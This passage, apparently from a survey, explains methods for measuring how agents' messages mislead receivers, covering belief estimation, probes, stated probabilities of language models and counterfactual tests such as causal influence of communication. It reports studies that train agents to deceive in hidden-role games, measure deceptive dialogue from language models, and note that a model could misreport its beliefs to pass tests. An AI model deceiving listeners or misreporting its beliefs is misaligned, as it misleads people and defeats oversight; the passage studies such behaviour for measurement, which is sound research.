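The scores in the previous section all use the receiver's probabilities before and after a message. A trained network usually outputs only actions, so an experimenter must estimate its beliefs indirectly. The five main methods are counting which states accompany each message, training a second model to read the state from the receiver's activations, inferring beliefs from the receiver's choices, building the receiver with an explicit belief model, and, if the receiver is a language model, asking it.

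The frozen receiver from the previous section is a useful test of these methods. It still gives Good a probability of 2/3 after m1, although the sender now sends m1 in every round and the calibrated posterior is 1/3. A method that measures what this receiver believes should return 2/3.

| Method | What it requires | Probability of Good after m1 for the frozen receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | The sender's messages and the true states | 1/3 |
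| Probing activations | The receiver's activations and the true states | 2/3 if the probe learned from old rounds, 1/3 if from new ones |
| Working back from choices | The receiver's choices under several known payoffs | 2/3 |
| Explicit belief model | An agent designed with one | 2/3 if the model stopped learning with the receiver, 1/3 if it went on |
| Asking | A receiver that uses language | Whatever it states, which may differ from what its choices imply |

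### Counting states per message

To estimate posteriors by counting, the experimenter runs the sender's current policy for many rounds and records the state and message in each. The estimated posterior of a state given a message is the fraction of rounds with that message in which the state occurred. In 600 rounds of the running example, m1 would occur with Good about 200 times and with Bad about 100 times, so the estimated posterior of Good given m1 would be about 2/3. If there are few states and the sender's network outputs message probabilities, the experimenter can avoid sampling error by using those probabilities in Bayes' rule.

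The result is what a calibrated receiver would believe. Because the method uses no information about the actual receiver, it returns the same posterior whether that receiver trusts m1 completely or ignores it. The method suits questions about the sender's code, but it can't show whether a particular receiver was misled.

Receivers often have observations of their own, and the experimenter then has to count separately for each combination of message and observation. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) defines a receiver's belief as the probability of what the sender observed, given the message and the receiver's own observation. The agents in that paper sent vectors of 64 real numbers, which almost never repeat, so counting was impossible. Andreas and colleagues instead trained a separate network to estimate how likely the sender was to produce a given vector after each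 observation, and applied Bayes' rule to those estimates.

They aimed to translate learned messages into English, treating two messages as having the same meaning if they induce the same beliefs. For each learned message, their program finds the human phrase whose posterior has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the message's own, averaged over the contexts in which the message is likely. The human posteriors come from a model fitted to records of people's language. In the running example, suppose people said "good" only in Good, "bad" only in Bad, and "either" regardless of the state. The divergence from m1 to "good" or "bad" is infinite, because each phrase rules out a state that m1 leaves possible, while the divergence to "either" is 1/3 bit. The program would therefore translate m1 as "either", whereas an experimenter might have written "good".

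Andreas and colleagues prove that this kind of translation can do only limited harm to a listener that acts optimally on its beliefs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the divergence is at most D nats (a nat is 1.443 bits), the listener's expected reward falls by at most √(2D). For example, a divergence of 0.02 nats lowers it by at most 0.2.

They tested the method on colours, photographs of birds, and a driving game in which two cars that can't see each other have to avoid a collision. In one test, a listener read a translated message and guessed which of two states the sender had been in. In the driving game, a simulated human listener guessed correctly 57% of the time from the agents' translated messages, and the agents guessed correctly 61% of the time from translated human messages. Random translations gave 50% in both directions, and choosing the phrase people most often used in the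 same situations gave 45%. Without translation, the agents scored 85% with each other and the human pairing scored 77%, so matching by belief did best of the translation methods but still lost much of the information. The simulated listener agreed with real people's judgements in 77% to 83% of cases, depending on the game.

### Small samples exaggerate information

Counts from a limited number of rounds make messages look more informative than they are. If a sender picks its messages at random, the true mutual information between state and message is zero. In any finite sample, though, some messages will happen to accompany some states more often than others, and the estimate can't fall below zero to compensate. Over N independent rounds it averages about

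(states − 1) × (messages − 1) ÷ (2N) nats

The formula comes from the G-test, a standard test of independence. The test statistic is 2N times the estimated mutual information in nats, and when the variables are independent it averages about (states − 1) × (messages − 1).

With 10 states, 20 messages and 1,000 rounds, the bias is 9 × 19 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0855 nats, or 0.123 bit. That is more than a quarter of the 0.459 bit in the running example, even though the messages carry no information. The formula is reliable only if the sample contains several rounds for each combination of state and message. When a sender chooses at random among 100,000 messages, 1,000 rounds will contain hardly any repeats. Almost every message then appears to identify its state perfectly, and the estimate comes close to the full uncertainty about the state.

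A shuffled-message control shows how large the bias is in a given data set. The experimenter keeps the states in order, shuffles the messages across rounds and recalculates the mutual information, perhaps a thousand times. Shuffling preserves the frequency of each state and each message but breaks the link between them. If the original estimate is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, the data give no evidence that the messages carry information. If one state lasts for several rounds, the experimenter should shuffle whole episodes, because the rounds within an episode aren't independent.

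Subtracting the shuffled average from the original estimate gives a rough correction, but it subtracts too much if the code is sharp, because state-message combinations that never occur don't add to the bias. If K combinations can occur, the leading term of the bias is (K − states − messages + 1) ÷ (2N). In the running example, m2 never occurs in Good, so K is 3 and the leading term is zero, while the shuffled estimates average 1/(2N).

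Small samples also distort the scores of individual messages. A message that occurs once gets a posterior of 1 for the state it came with, so it can't look misleading. To avoid this, the experimenter can estimate posteriors from one set of rounds and score them on another. By the identity in the previous section, inaccurate posteriors gain less than the mutual information on new rounds. The average on new rounds therefore tends to be too low, while the average on the original rounds tends to be too high, so the true value usually lies between them. The experimenter should also add a small count to every combination of message and state before scoring, because a combination missing from the first set could otherwise produce an infinite loss.

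### Probing the receiver's activations

A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that predicts the state from a network's internal activations. The experimenter runs the receiver for many rounds, records its activations just after each message arrives, and trains the probe on some of these rounds with the true states as labels. On the remaining rounds, the probe's output is used as the estimate of the receiver's posterior. A second probe, trained on activations from just before the message, estimates the prior. If the network receives the message at the same time as its other inputs, the experimenter can estimate the prior by sending a blank message, but a receiver that wasn't trained on blank messages may respond unpredictably.

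Probing and counting can give different posteriors. If m1 and m2 produce the same activations, a probe can only return the prior of 1/3 for Good after either message, whereas counting gives 2/3 after m1 and 0 after m2. The activations may also hold the receiver's own observations and its memory of earlier rounds, which simple counts omit. A linear probe will miss any information in the activations that no linear rule can read.

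A deeper problem is that the labels come from the experimenter. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that labels inject outside information, which makes it hard to interpret a probe's output as the model's own belief. In the frozen receiver, a probe trained on old rounds learns that the activations for m1 accompany Good two times out of three, while a probe trained on new rounds learns that they do so one time out of three, even though the receiver is the same network. Each probe has in effect counted how often each state occurs with each message, using the activations as a stand-in for the message. Training on the old rounds gives the right answer only because this receiver was calibrated at the time.

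For the same reason, a probe can find information that the receiver never uses. Suppose the receiver always rejects because its last layer gives no weight to the message. Its first layer may still contain a copy of the message, and a probe there would output 2/3 after m1 and 0 after m2. A probe on an untrained network with random weights might do equally well, so such a network is a useful control.

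Even if the trained network does better than the control, the experimenter still has to alter the activations the probe reads and check whether the receiver's actions change. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) describes a test of this kind by Sobotka and colleagues, who studied language models playing games with hidden information. Linear probes recovered the hidden variables from the models' activations, but altering those representations only partially changed the models' actions.

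### Working back from choices

A receiver's choices depend on its beliefs and its payoffs, so an experimenter who knows the payoffs can infer the beliefs from the choices. In the running example, a single choice only bounds the belief, but varying the payoffs measures it more precisely. Suppose accepting earns 1 in Good and loses c in Bad, while rejecting earns nothing. The receiver should accept if its probability of Good is above c/(1 + c). The frozen receiver, which acts on a belief of 2/3, will accept when c is below 2 and reject when c is above 2, so the value of c at which it switches reveals that belief. Repeating the procedure without the message gives the prior.

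This works only if the receiver observes the payoffs and has learned to respond to them. A network trained on one set of payoffs won't respond when the experimenter changes a reward it can't see. Its action probabilities are a poor substitute for varied payoffs. In a common model of noisy choice, the odds of accepting are e^(d/T), where d is the expected advantage of accepting and T is the amount of noise. If the receiver in the running example accepts 90% of the time after m1, its belief could be 2/3 with T = 0.15 or 0.9 with T = 0.36. Policy-gradient training also tends to push action probabilities towards 0 or 1 while one action pays better, even if the evidence about the state stays the same.

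A listener can also act correctly while holding a wrong belief. Andreas and colleagues imagine two languages for describing three shapes. One has a word for each shape, while the other has only "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. A listener who knows only "few" and "many" has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the shape. When the shape is a hexagon, only the word "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever, but it also gives the listener a maximally inaccurate belief about the shape.

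In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether a single belief can explain many choices. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, predicting the results of social-science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy among them. For each case they collected three probability judgements and 13 decisions. Many of the decisions differed only in wording. For example, acting if the probability is above one third is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins 2 or loses 1.

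They inferred one number between 0 and 1 for each case from some of these outputs, and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, against 50% by chance. Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to wording. They often required a higher probability before acting if the decision was presented as a bet, so inferring their beliefs from the stated payoffs would give the wrong result.

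### Building a belief model into the agent

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) gave their agents a component that outputs beliefs directly. The agents play Rescue the General, whose main scenario has four blue soldiers, one red and one green moving around a map. The blue soldiers know where a general is and have to drag the general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. Red has to find and shoot the general, while green earns points by harvesting trees. The hidden state is each soldier's role, and only red can see which team the others belong to. There are no messages, so the signals are the soldiers' actions, since how they move and shoot can reveal or disguise their roles.

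Each agent has a policy module that chooses actions and a deception module that contains the belief model. The deception module predicts the other players' roles and actions, and what each of them predicts about the agent itself. During training, it learns from the true roles and the other agents' actual predictions.

The researchers used these predictions to reward red for misleading other players. Red's bonus for an action is −log ρ, where

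ρ = P(action | red's true role) ÷ P(action)

P(action) is an average over the roles red might have, weighted by red's estimate of how probable another player considers each one. By Bayes' rule, ρ is the factor by which the action changes that player's belief in red's true role. The bonus is therefore the negative of the change in that player's log score. In the running example, sending m1 in Bad has ρ = (1/4) ÷ (1/2) = 1/2, so it would earn a bonus of log 2. The formula assumes the other players update by Bayes' rule, although the agents in the game don't do so explicitly.

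Aitchison and colleagues trained four runs with the bonus for red and four without it, each for 300 million interactions. At the end of training, blue players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617 ± 0.08 with the bonus and 0.707 ± 0.07 without it (95% confidence intervals). Red, which sees the roles of nearby players, scored 0.995. The researchers calculate that a blue player that knew its own role and guessed the others from the team sizes would score 0.659. They conclude that the deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if blue had observed nothing.

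That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The two confidence intervals overlap, and both contain 0.659. That baseline is also doubtful. Of the other five players, three are blue, one is red and one is green, so guessing from team sizes gives these roles probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The average probability of the true role across all six players, including the blue player itself, is then 0.53, or 0.45 with the geometric average that the researchers use for their results. They removed a player before half of the training games, which may explain some of the difference. If the lower figures are right, blue learned something about the roles in both conditions.

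The bonus raised red's average score from −8.71 to −7.21, where a rescue scores −10 and killing the general scores 10. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy but eventually did equally well. Without the bonus, red did not learn to disguise its role. Green became increasingly deceptive even though it received no bonus, possibly because red was imitating green, so green had to avoid being attacked by blue.

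The deception module has its own weights and the policy module doesn't use its output. The reported probabilities therefore show what a network could infer from a blue player's observations, but not which beliefs guided that player's actions. A belief model would be better evidence of those beliefs if the policy received only that model's output. The model would also need to be trained to predict the true states, since training on reward alone could make its outputs an arbitrary code rather than probabilities.

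### Asking a language model

If the receiver is a language model, the experimenter can copy the conversation just before the message arrives and ask one copy for the probability of each state, then add the message to another copy and ask again. The questions then don't affect the original conversation. Each question needs to be asked several times. Smolin and Wilder let two models reason about a case before stating a probability, and about half of the variation in their answers to the same case depended on which reasoning they had generated. Models also sometimes state a probability of zero for the true state, which makes the log-score loss infinite. Smolin and Wilder therefore limit stated probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999.

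Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure deception by the change in a listener's beliefs. They describe the state as a list of facts, each true (1) or false (0), and add up the absolute gaps between these values and the listener's beliefs. Their measure is

belief misalignment = (total gap after − total gap before) ÷ number of the speaker's messages

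In the running example, m1 scores 2/3 − 1/3 = +1/3 in Bad and −1/3 in Good.

Language models held dialogues with each other in four tasks: selling a house viewing, giving nutrition advice, asking for a charity donation and bargaining over a set of items. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness from 1 to 5. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.788 with their ratings. The next best measure, at 0.738, was the size of the change in the listener's beliefs, regardless of direction. Three measures based on a language model's judgement of the speaker's statements had correlations between 0.584 and 0.672. With 60 dialogues, a rough 95% interval for the top correlation runs from 0.67 to 0.87, so its lead is uncertain. The comparison also tests how well each measure agrees with human impressions of deceptiveness, not how well it captures what the listener believed.

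A separate language model inferred the listener's beliefs from the dialogue and the listener's private information, so they are an observer's estimate. The absolute gap is also not a proper scoring rule, so it can make an overconfident listener look less misled than a calibrated one. In the running example, a calibrated receiver has an average gap of 4/9 after m1, while a receiver certain of Good has an average gap of only 1/3.

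Abdulhai and colleagues also used the measure as a training signal for reinforcement learning. In the house task, the trained model scored 0.11 on a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1, while a comparable instruction-tuned model scored 0.49. Its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Because they trained and tested the model with the same measure, the improvement isn't independent evidence that listeners ended up with more accurate beliefs.

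Yamin and colleagues tested whether language models' stated beliefs match their decisions. They asked four models for the probability of a medical diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. If the stated probability included all the information a model had about the diagnosis, the decision would not help to predict the true diagnosis beyond what the probability already predicted. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the estimated mutual information between decision and diagnosis, given the stated probability, was above zero. The stated probabilities therefore seemed to leave out some of the information the models had.

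Adding the decision often improved predictions of the diagnosis only slightly. It reduced the prediction error by an average of 5% to 6% for the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models and by 15% for Llama. Only eight of the 16 individual reductions were clearly above zero, so sampling bias may account for part of the mutual information. The decisions usually moved in the expected direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception. Yamin and colleagues caution that a model could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

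Stated probabilities are more useful for stronger models. For the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, one stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from all other outputs. Kingston and colleagues found a much weaker connection in three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five games, including simplified forms of poker, and stated their beliefs about the opponent's hidden information. On average, 25% to 29% of the probability in those beliefs would have had to move to match the posterior for an opponent playing an equilibrium strategy. The models put only 39% to 53% of their action probability on a best response to their stated beliefs, compared with 36% to 38% by chance.

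*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in four out of five cases, probes recovered hidden facts, such as an opponent's cards, more accurately than the models stated them. But a more accurate estimate of the facts is not always a better measure of belief. If a message has misled the receiver, a correct estimate of its belief must include the error, and a probe trained on the true states may output the truth instead.

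## Testing the listener by changing the message

A message can't mislead a receiver that ignores it. The belief estimates in the previous section don't show whether the receiver uses the message, since counting and probing can both find information that never affects the receiver's actions. An experimenter can check by changing the message, holding everything else fixed, and recording whether the receiver acts differently.

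### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues define positive signalling and positive listening very broadly. Any statistical link between an agent's messages and its observations or actions counts as signalling. A receiver counts as listening if at least one message changes its expected behaviour compared with an input of all zeros. Most agents with a channel will meet both definitions to some degree, so experimenters need to measure how much they signal and listen.

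A common measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and the same agent's next action a:

SC = sum over a and m of p(a, m) × log [p(a, m) ÷ (p(a) × p(m))]

Here p(a, m) is the share of episodes in which the agent sent m and then did a. The sender in the running example only sends a message, so the nearest equivalent is the mutual information between state and message, which is 0.459 bit. The formula doesn't include the receiver, so the score can be high even if the receiver ignores every message.

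Another measure, instantaneous coordination, puts the other agent's action into the same formula. In the running example it equals 1 bit, because the receiver accepts after m1, rejects after m2, and gets each message half the time. If the receiver instead saw the state for itself and ignored the messages, accepting in Good and rejecting in Bad, its actions would still fit the messages in five rounds out of six, and the score would be 0.459 bit. This is a counterexample to Lowe and colleagues' claim that a positive score is sufficient for positive listening.

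The score can also fail to detect real listening. Lowe and colleagues imagine an agent that always announces its action truthfully and a partner that always makes the best reply. If the payoffs change at random every round, the best reply to a given announcement changes too. Over many rounds, each announcement is paired with each reply equally often, so the score is zero.

### Agents that signalled but barely listened

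Lowe and colleagues tested whether signalling implies listening by training pairs of agents on matrix games, in which a table gives both agents' payoffs for every pair of actions. The agents' interests overlapped only in part. The agents had 2, 4 or 8 actions each and 4, 6 or 10 possible messages. In every round, both agents saw all the payoffs, one sent a message, the other replied, and then they acted simultaneously.

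When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. The researchers then drew new payoffs each round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, which made the other agent's action harder to predict. Speaker consistency in the 2×2 games rose to about 0.2 nats, compared with 0.001 for random messages. In plots of the policies, one agent clearly signalled its next action, which seemed to confirm that communication had emerged.

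The researchers repeated the training with three changes, one at a time. The table shows speaker consistency in nats.

| Training condition | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

From the start of training, each agent in the scrambled condition received a random message instead of the one its partner had sent. The messages agents sent could therefore have no effect, yet speaker consistency stayed about the same. The average reward also stayed about the same, at 1.42 with scrambling and 1.43 without it in the 2×2 games.

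The correlation arose because each agent used the same hidden layers to choose its actions and its messages. For an agent to choose actions well, its last shared layer has to separate situations that call for different actions. The message output reads from that layer, so messages tend to vary with the action even if the message output is untrained. Most of the correlation disappeared when actions and messages had separate networks. The researchers found the same pattern when they gave agents a memory of the previous five rounds and used a different learning algorithm.

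They also trained probes to predict an agent's action from what its partner could observe. Leaving out the message didn't significantly reduce the probes' accuracy, which suggests that the payoffs already supplied the same information and the agents had little to gain by listening. The agents' networks still gave the message inputs weights about as large as those on the payoffs, so large input weights aren't evidence that a receiver uses its messages.

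Speaker consistency in the 2×2 games was far below its maximum of 0.693 nats, so an observer who read the messages as announcements of intent would have found many false ones. But in most games, replacing a false announcement with a true one would hardly have changed what the other agent did.

### The causal influence of communication

Lowe and colleagues established this with a measure of listening that they call the causal influence of communication, or CIC. The one-step version works as follows:

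1. Start a new test game and record what each agent observes.
2. For every possible message m, take from the sender's network the probability p(m) that it would send m, given its observation.
3. Give the receiver each message in turn, leaving its own observation unchanged, and record its action probabilities p(a | m).
4. Multiply the two to get p(a, m), and sum over the messages to get p(a).
5. Put these probabilities into the mutual information formula, and average the results over many games.

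Unlike instantaneous coordination, CIC is calculated within each game before any averaging. If the receiver can see the state and ignores the messages, its action probabilities don't change in step 3, so CIC is zero.

CIC is at its minimum when changing the message has no effect on the action. It was within 2% of that minimum in 89.3% of the 2×2 test games, 97.9% of the 4×4 games and 99.9% of the 8×8 games. The reported minimums are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, but the algorithm as published has a minimum of zero. When the receiver ignores the message, p(a, m) equals p(a) × p(m), so their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

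The three minimums are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of messages. A program that averaged p(a, m) over the M messages in step 4, instead of summing, would produce all three values. It would make p(a) M times too small, which adds exactly ln M to the result whatever the agents' policies. The paper doesn't mention averaging here. If it was done, the average influence in the 2×2 games was 1.408 − 1.386 = 0.022 nats, about 3% of the maximum for two actions. The added constant also loosens the 2% margin in larger games, where it allows 0.046 nats of influence instead of 0.028.

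In the running example, the receiver always accepts after m1 and rejects after m2, so CIC equals the uncertainty about which message the sender will send in each state. In Bad, the sender sends m1 a quarter of the time and m2 otherwise, so CIC is 0.811 bit. In Good, the sender always sends m1, so the algorithm gives m2 no weight and CIC is zero, even though the receiver follows the message just as closely and would reject if m2 arrived.

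A deterministic sender, which always sends the same message in a given state, therefore has a CIC of zero however closely the receiver follows it. If the sender in the running example became honest, sending m1 only in Good and m2 only in Bad, CIC would be zero in both states. Lowe and colleagues list a positive CIC as necessary for positive listening, but that holds only if the sender varies its messages. Their senders' messages did vary, with an average entropy of 1.116 nats out of a possible 1.386 in the 2×2 games, so deterministic sending doesn't explain their low CIC readings.

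Other researchers weight the messages differently. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a version of CIC that conditions on the receiver's observations but not the sender's, so each message is weighted by its frequency given those observations. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, give every message equal weight. Their "message effect" is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the receiver's behaviour after the actual message and its average behaviour over all messages. The table shows the average for each choice of weights, where q is again the share of Bad rounds in which the sender sends m1.

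| Weight of each message | q = 1/4 | q = 0 (honest sender) |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's policy in the actual state | 0.541 bit | 0 |
| Frequency given what the receiver observes | 1 bit | 0.918 bit |
| Equal | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Bouchacourt and Baroni tested agents that shared a reward for choosing the better of two tools for a fruit. One agent saw the tools and the other saw the fruit, and they took turns sending one of ten symbols until one chose a tool. Among agents without memory, those that could communicate chose correctly 96.9% of the time, compared with 84.8% for those that could not. The message effect from the agent that saw the fruit to the one that saw the tools averaged 5.0 with communication and 0.133 without it.

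With ten equally weighted messages, however, the exact formula can't exceed ln 10, or 2.303 nats. The excess may come from estimation, because Bouchacourt and Baroni approximated the average behaviour with ten random messages, and ten draws with replacement omit the actual message about 35% of the time. If the other messages rarely lead to the same behaviour, the estimate can then be very large. Before measuring trained agents, an experimenter should run the program on a receiver that ignores every message and on one that copies every message, since the correct answers for both are known.

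### Measuring harm and benefit

CIC does not distinguish influence that helps the receiver from influence that harms it. If the receiver in the running example did the opposite of what it does now, rejecting after m1 and accepting after m2, its average payoff would fall from 5/6 to 1/6, but its CIC in each state would not change. *Biases for Emergent Communication* uses a similar measure to train listeners to respond to messages, and warns that most ways of responding make the agents worse at their task.

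To find out whether a message harmed its receiver, an experimenter has to compare payoffs, or log scores if there is a good estimate of the receiver's beliefs. The table gives the receiver's payoff in the running example under four interventions, with its network held fixed. The receiver treats silence as uninformative, so it rejects when it gets no message.

| State and message | Share of rounds | Actual message | Other message | Silence | Shuffled messages | State revealed |
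|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, m1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Bad, m1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Bad, m2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average | | 5/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The experimenter replays the round with another message the sender could have sent, keeping the state and the receiver's observations and memory the same. Replacing m1 with m2 in Bad raises the receiver's payoff from 0 to 1 and lowers the sender's from 1 to 0, so m1 harms the receiver and benefits the sender compared with m2. In Good, the same replacement lowers both payoffs by 1.

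With more than two messages, the result depends on the replacement. The experimenter could draw it from the sender's policy in the same state. In Bad, m1 then has an average effect of −3/4 on the receiver and m2 an effect of +1/4. Since the sender uses m2 three times as often, the effects average to zero. This average is always zero because the replacements have the same distribution as the originals. This method can therefore compare individual messages within a state, but it can't show whether the sender's policy as a whole helps or harms the receiver.

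**Silencing the sender.** The experimenter again replays the round, this time without a message and with everything else unchanged. In the running example, m1 has an effect of +1 in Good and −1 in Bad, while m2 has no effect because the receiver would have rejected anyway. The average effect is +1/6. This comparison corresponds to using the prior as the baseline for beliefs, and it works only if the receiver responds sensibly to silence.

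Lowe and colleagues instead recommend training new agents without a channel and comparing their reward with that of agents trained with one. This shows what the channel contributes over all of training. But both agents may learn different policies without the channel, so the comparison can't show whether a particular message caused a loss.

Shuffling messages across episodes gives the receiver messages from other rounds. Its network, the states and the overall frequency of each message stay the same, but the messages no longer depend on the state. The frozen receiver still responds to each message as before. It accepts half the time in either state, so it is right half the time, compared with 2/3 under silence and 5/6 with the real messages. An experimenter who compares real messages only with shuffled ones would measure a benefit of 1/3, twice the 1/6 benefit over silence.

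The error is more serious when the sender has become less honest. The next table shows how often the frozen receiver is right as q rises.

| q | Real messages | Shuffled messages | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 3/4 | 0.500 | 0.389 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

At q = 3/4, the receiver earns 0.111 more with the real messages than with shuffled ones, but it would earn even more with no messages. At q = 1, every message is m1, so shuffling changes nothing and the test finds no effect, even though the messages halve the receiver's payoff. Shuffling tests whether the match between messages and states matters to the receiver. To test whether the receiver would be better off without the channel, we can remove the messages. The scrambling by Lowe and colleagues avoids the problem because it lasted throughout training, so the receivers could learn to ignore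 the messages.

**Revealing the state.** The experimenter compares the receiver's action after the message with its action when it knows the state, keeping the state and payoffs fixed. In the running example, when a message is sent, the receiver falls short of its informed payoff only after m1 in Bad. But a shortfall doesn't by itself show that the message caused the mistake. Under silence in Good, the receiver also falls 1 short, although nobody has misled it. Many trained receivers have no input for the state. For these, the experimenter has to work out the best action from the payoffs or train the receiver with the state visible in some rounds. Some causal definitions of deception, covered in a later section, rely on the same comparison.

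### Effects that cancel out

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) combines silence and shuffling in a study of language models that pass each other internal activations instead of text. One or more agents work on a problem and pass on their activations, and a final agent gives the answer. The researchers compared the real message with no message and with a message of similar length that the sender had produced for another problem, keeping the receiver's context and settings the same.

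They split the total effect of the message on accuracy into two parts:

real − none = (other problem − none) + (real − other problem)

They call the last term the content-attributable gain. Unlike CIC, it can be positive or negative. The table shows their results in percentage points for two sizes of the Qwen3 model on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems). The last row applies the same split to the running example.

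| Test | Total effect | Other problem − none | Real − other problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B model | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B model | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4B model | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B model | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| Running example | +16.7 | −16.7 | +33.3 |

For the smaller model on GSM8K, a message for the wrong problem lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and the right content restored about 5. The 95% confidence intervals for both effects exclude zero. Because the two nearly cancel, a researcher who looked only at the total effect would have concluded that the channel hardly mattered. On MATH-500, much of the gain remained even when the message was about another problem, so that part of the gain can't have come from what the sender worked out about the current problem.

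The samples are small, with 60 and 40 problems for the two models on MATH-500, where the interval for the larger model's content gain includes zero. These agents also share a goal, so the study doesn't test senders that benefit from a receiver's mistakes.

Zhang and Emu also replaced the sender's message with one the receiver generated itself with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, the smaller model did 2 points worse with the sender's message than with its own, although the interval includes zero. The receiver may therefore not have needed another agent to benefit from content about the current problem.

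Their audit includes checks on the measuring program. For example, hiding the message from the receiver must reduce the measured influence to the level of numerical error, and replacing the real message with itself must give exactly zero. The first check would have exposed a constant like the one in the CIC values from the matrix games.

### Inputs the receiver never met in training

Lowe and colleagues advise against testing for useful communication by removing the channel from trained agents, because a network can respond erratically to unfamiliar inputs. Replacing every message with zeros might make a receiver fail even if the messages had never carried any information, and the drop in reward would look like evidence of listening. Their own definition of positive listening has the same weakness, since it uses an all-zero input as its baseline.

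Changing the message can measurably affect an agent that received no real messages in training. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained some agents without communication, giving them the same dummy symbol every time. When the researchers replaced that symbol with others, the average message effect on the agent with the tools was 0.133. This is small compared with 5.0, but it is above the 0.1 that they used as their threshold for a significant effect.

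A familiar message can also be paired with an observation that the receiver has never seen alongside it. Suppose the receiver in the running example could sometimes see that the state was Good. It would never have received m2 in such a round, so its response to that combination would depend on how its network generalised. Shuffling messages and weighting them equally both produce such combinations. Weighting messages by the sender's policy in the actual state avoids them, but makes CIC zero for a deterministic sender.

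One remedy is to replace some messages at random during training so that the receiver sees every combination, but this changes the code. In the running example, if a coin flip chose the message in 10% of rounds, the posterior probability of Good after m1 would fall from 0.667 to 0.633, and a calibrated receiver would trust m1 slightly less.

*Biases for Emergent Communication* prepares a receiver for silence by running it with zeros in place of messages and training its output to match its average behaviour when messages arrive. In the running example, such a receiver would accept half the time under silence and be right half the time, just as with shuffled messages. A receiver acting on its prior would always reject and be right two-thirds of the time. To get a baseline that reflects the prior, the experimenter should blank out messages in some training rounds, chosen without regard to the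 state, and reward the receiver as usual.

### Shared causes

Lowe and colleagues warn that an experimenter calculating CIC has to hold fixed everything else that could affect the receiver's action. Otherwise, a common cause of the message and the action, such as an observation that both agents share, could look like influence. This was easy in their matrix games because each round was independent of the last. In the game with fruit and tools, Bouchacourt and Baroni had to hold fixed the receiver's input, its memory from its previous turn and the sender's decision to continue the game.

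Logs of ordinary play can even give the wrong sign for a message's effect. In the running example, m1 improves the receiver's results on average and m2 leaves them unchanged. Yet m1 could look more harmful in the logs, because the receiver is right two-thirds of the time after m1 and always right after m2. This difference arises because the two messages arrive in different states. Under silence, the receiver would be right in only one-third of the rounds where m1 arrives and in all of the rounds where m2 arrives. The experimenter can separate the effect of the message from the effect of the state only by replaying the same rounds with a different message.

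### Delayed effects

One-step CIC measures only how a message affects the receiver's next action. If a message indicates which of two doors to open but the receiver has to fetch a key first, the receiver's next action is the same for either message, so CIC is zero.

*Biases for Emergent Communication* addresses half of this problem by measuring how much all the earlier messages together influence a single action. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) writes this as a difference in entropy:

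multi-step CIC = H(action | receiver's history without messages) − H(action | receiver's history with messages)

This would detect the message's influence when the receiver reaches the doors, but it wouldn't show which earlier messages mattered or how one message affects all of the receiver's later behaviour. To find that out, Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages from the sender's policy and following the game for a limited time after each.

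The experimenter then has to decide whether the sender's later messages can respond to the changed course of the game. If they can, the comparison measures the total effect of the original change. If the experimenter holds them fixed, it leaves out any effect that works through the sender's later choices. When a sender repeats a misleading message ten times, nine may have the same effect as ten, and replacing any single one would then wrongly suggest that none of them mattered.

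*Biases for Emergent Communication* avoided this difficulty by overriding the whole channel. One agent could find treasure in a set of tunnels but not reach it, while its partner could reach the treasure but had to search for it. Partway through the game, the researchers fixed the message to the symbol most strongly associated with a particular tunnel. They then measured how long the partner took to reach a point in that tunnel just before the treasure came into view, so that seeing the treasure couldn't explain a faster arrival. In both pairs of agents studied, the partner arrived significantly faster than when the channel worked normally.

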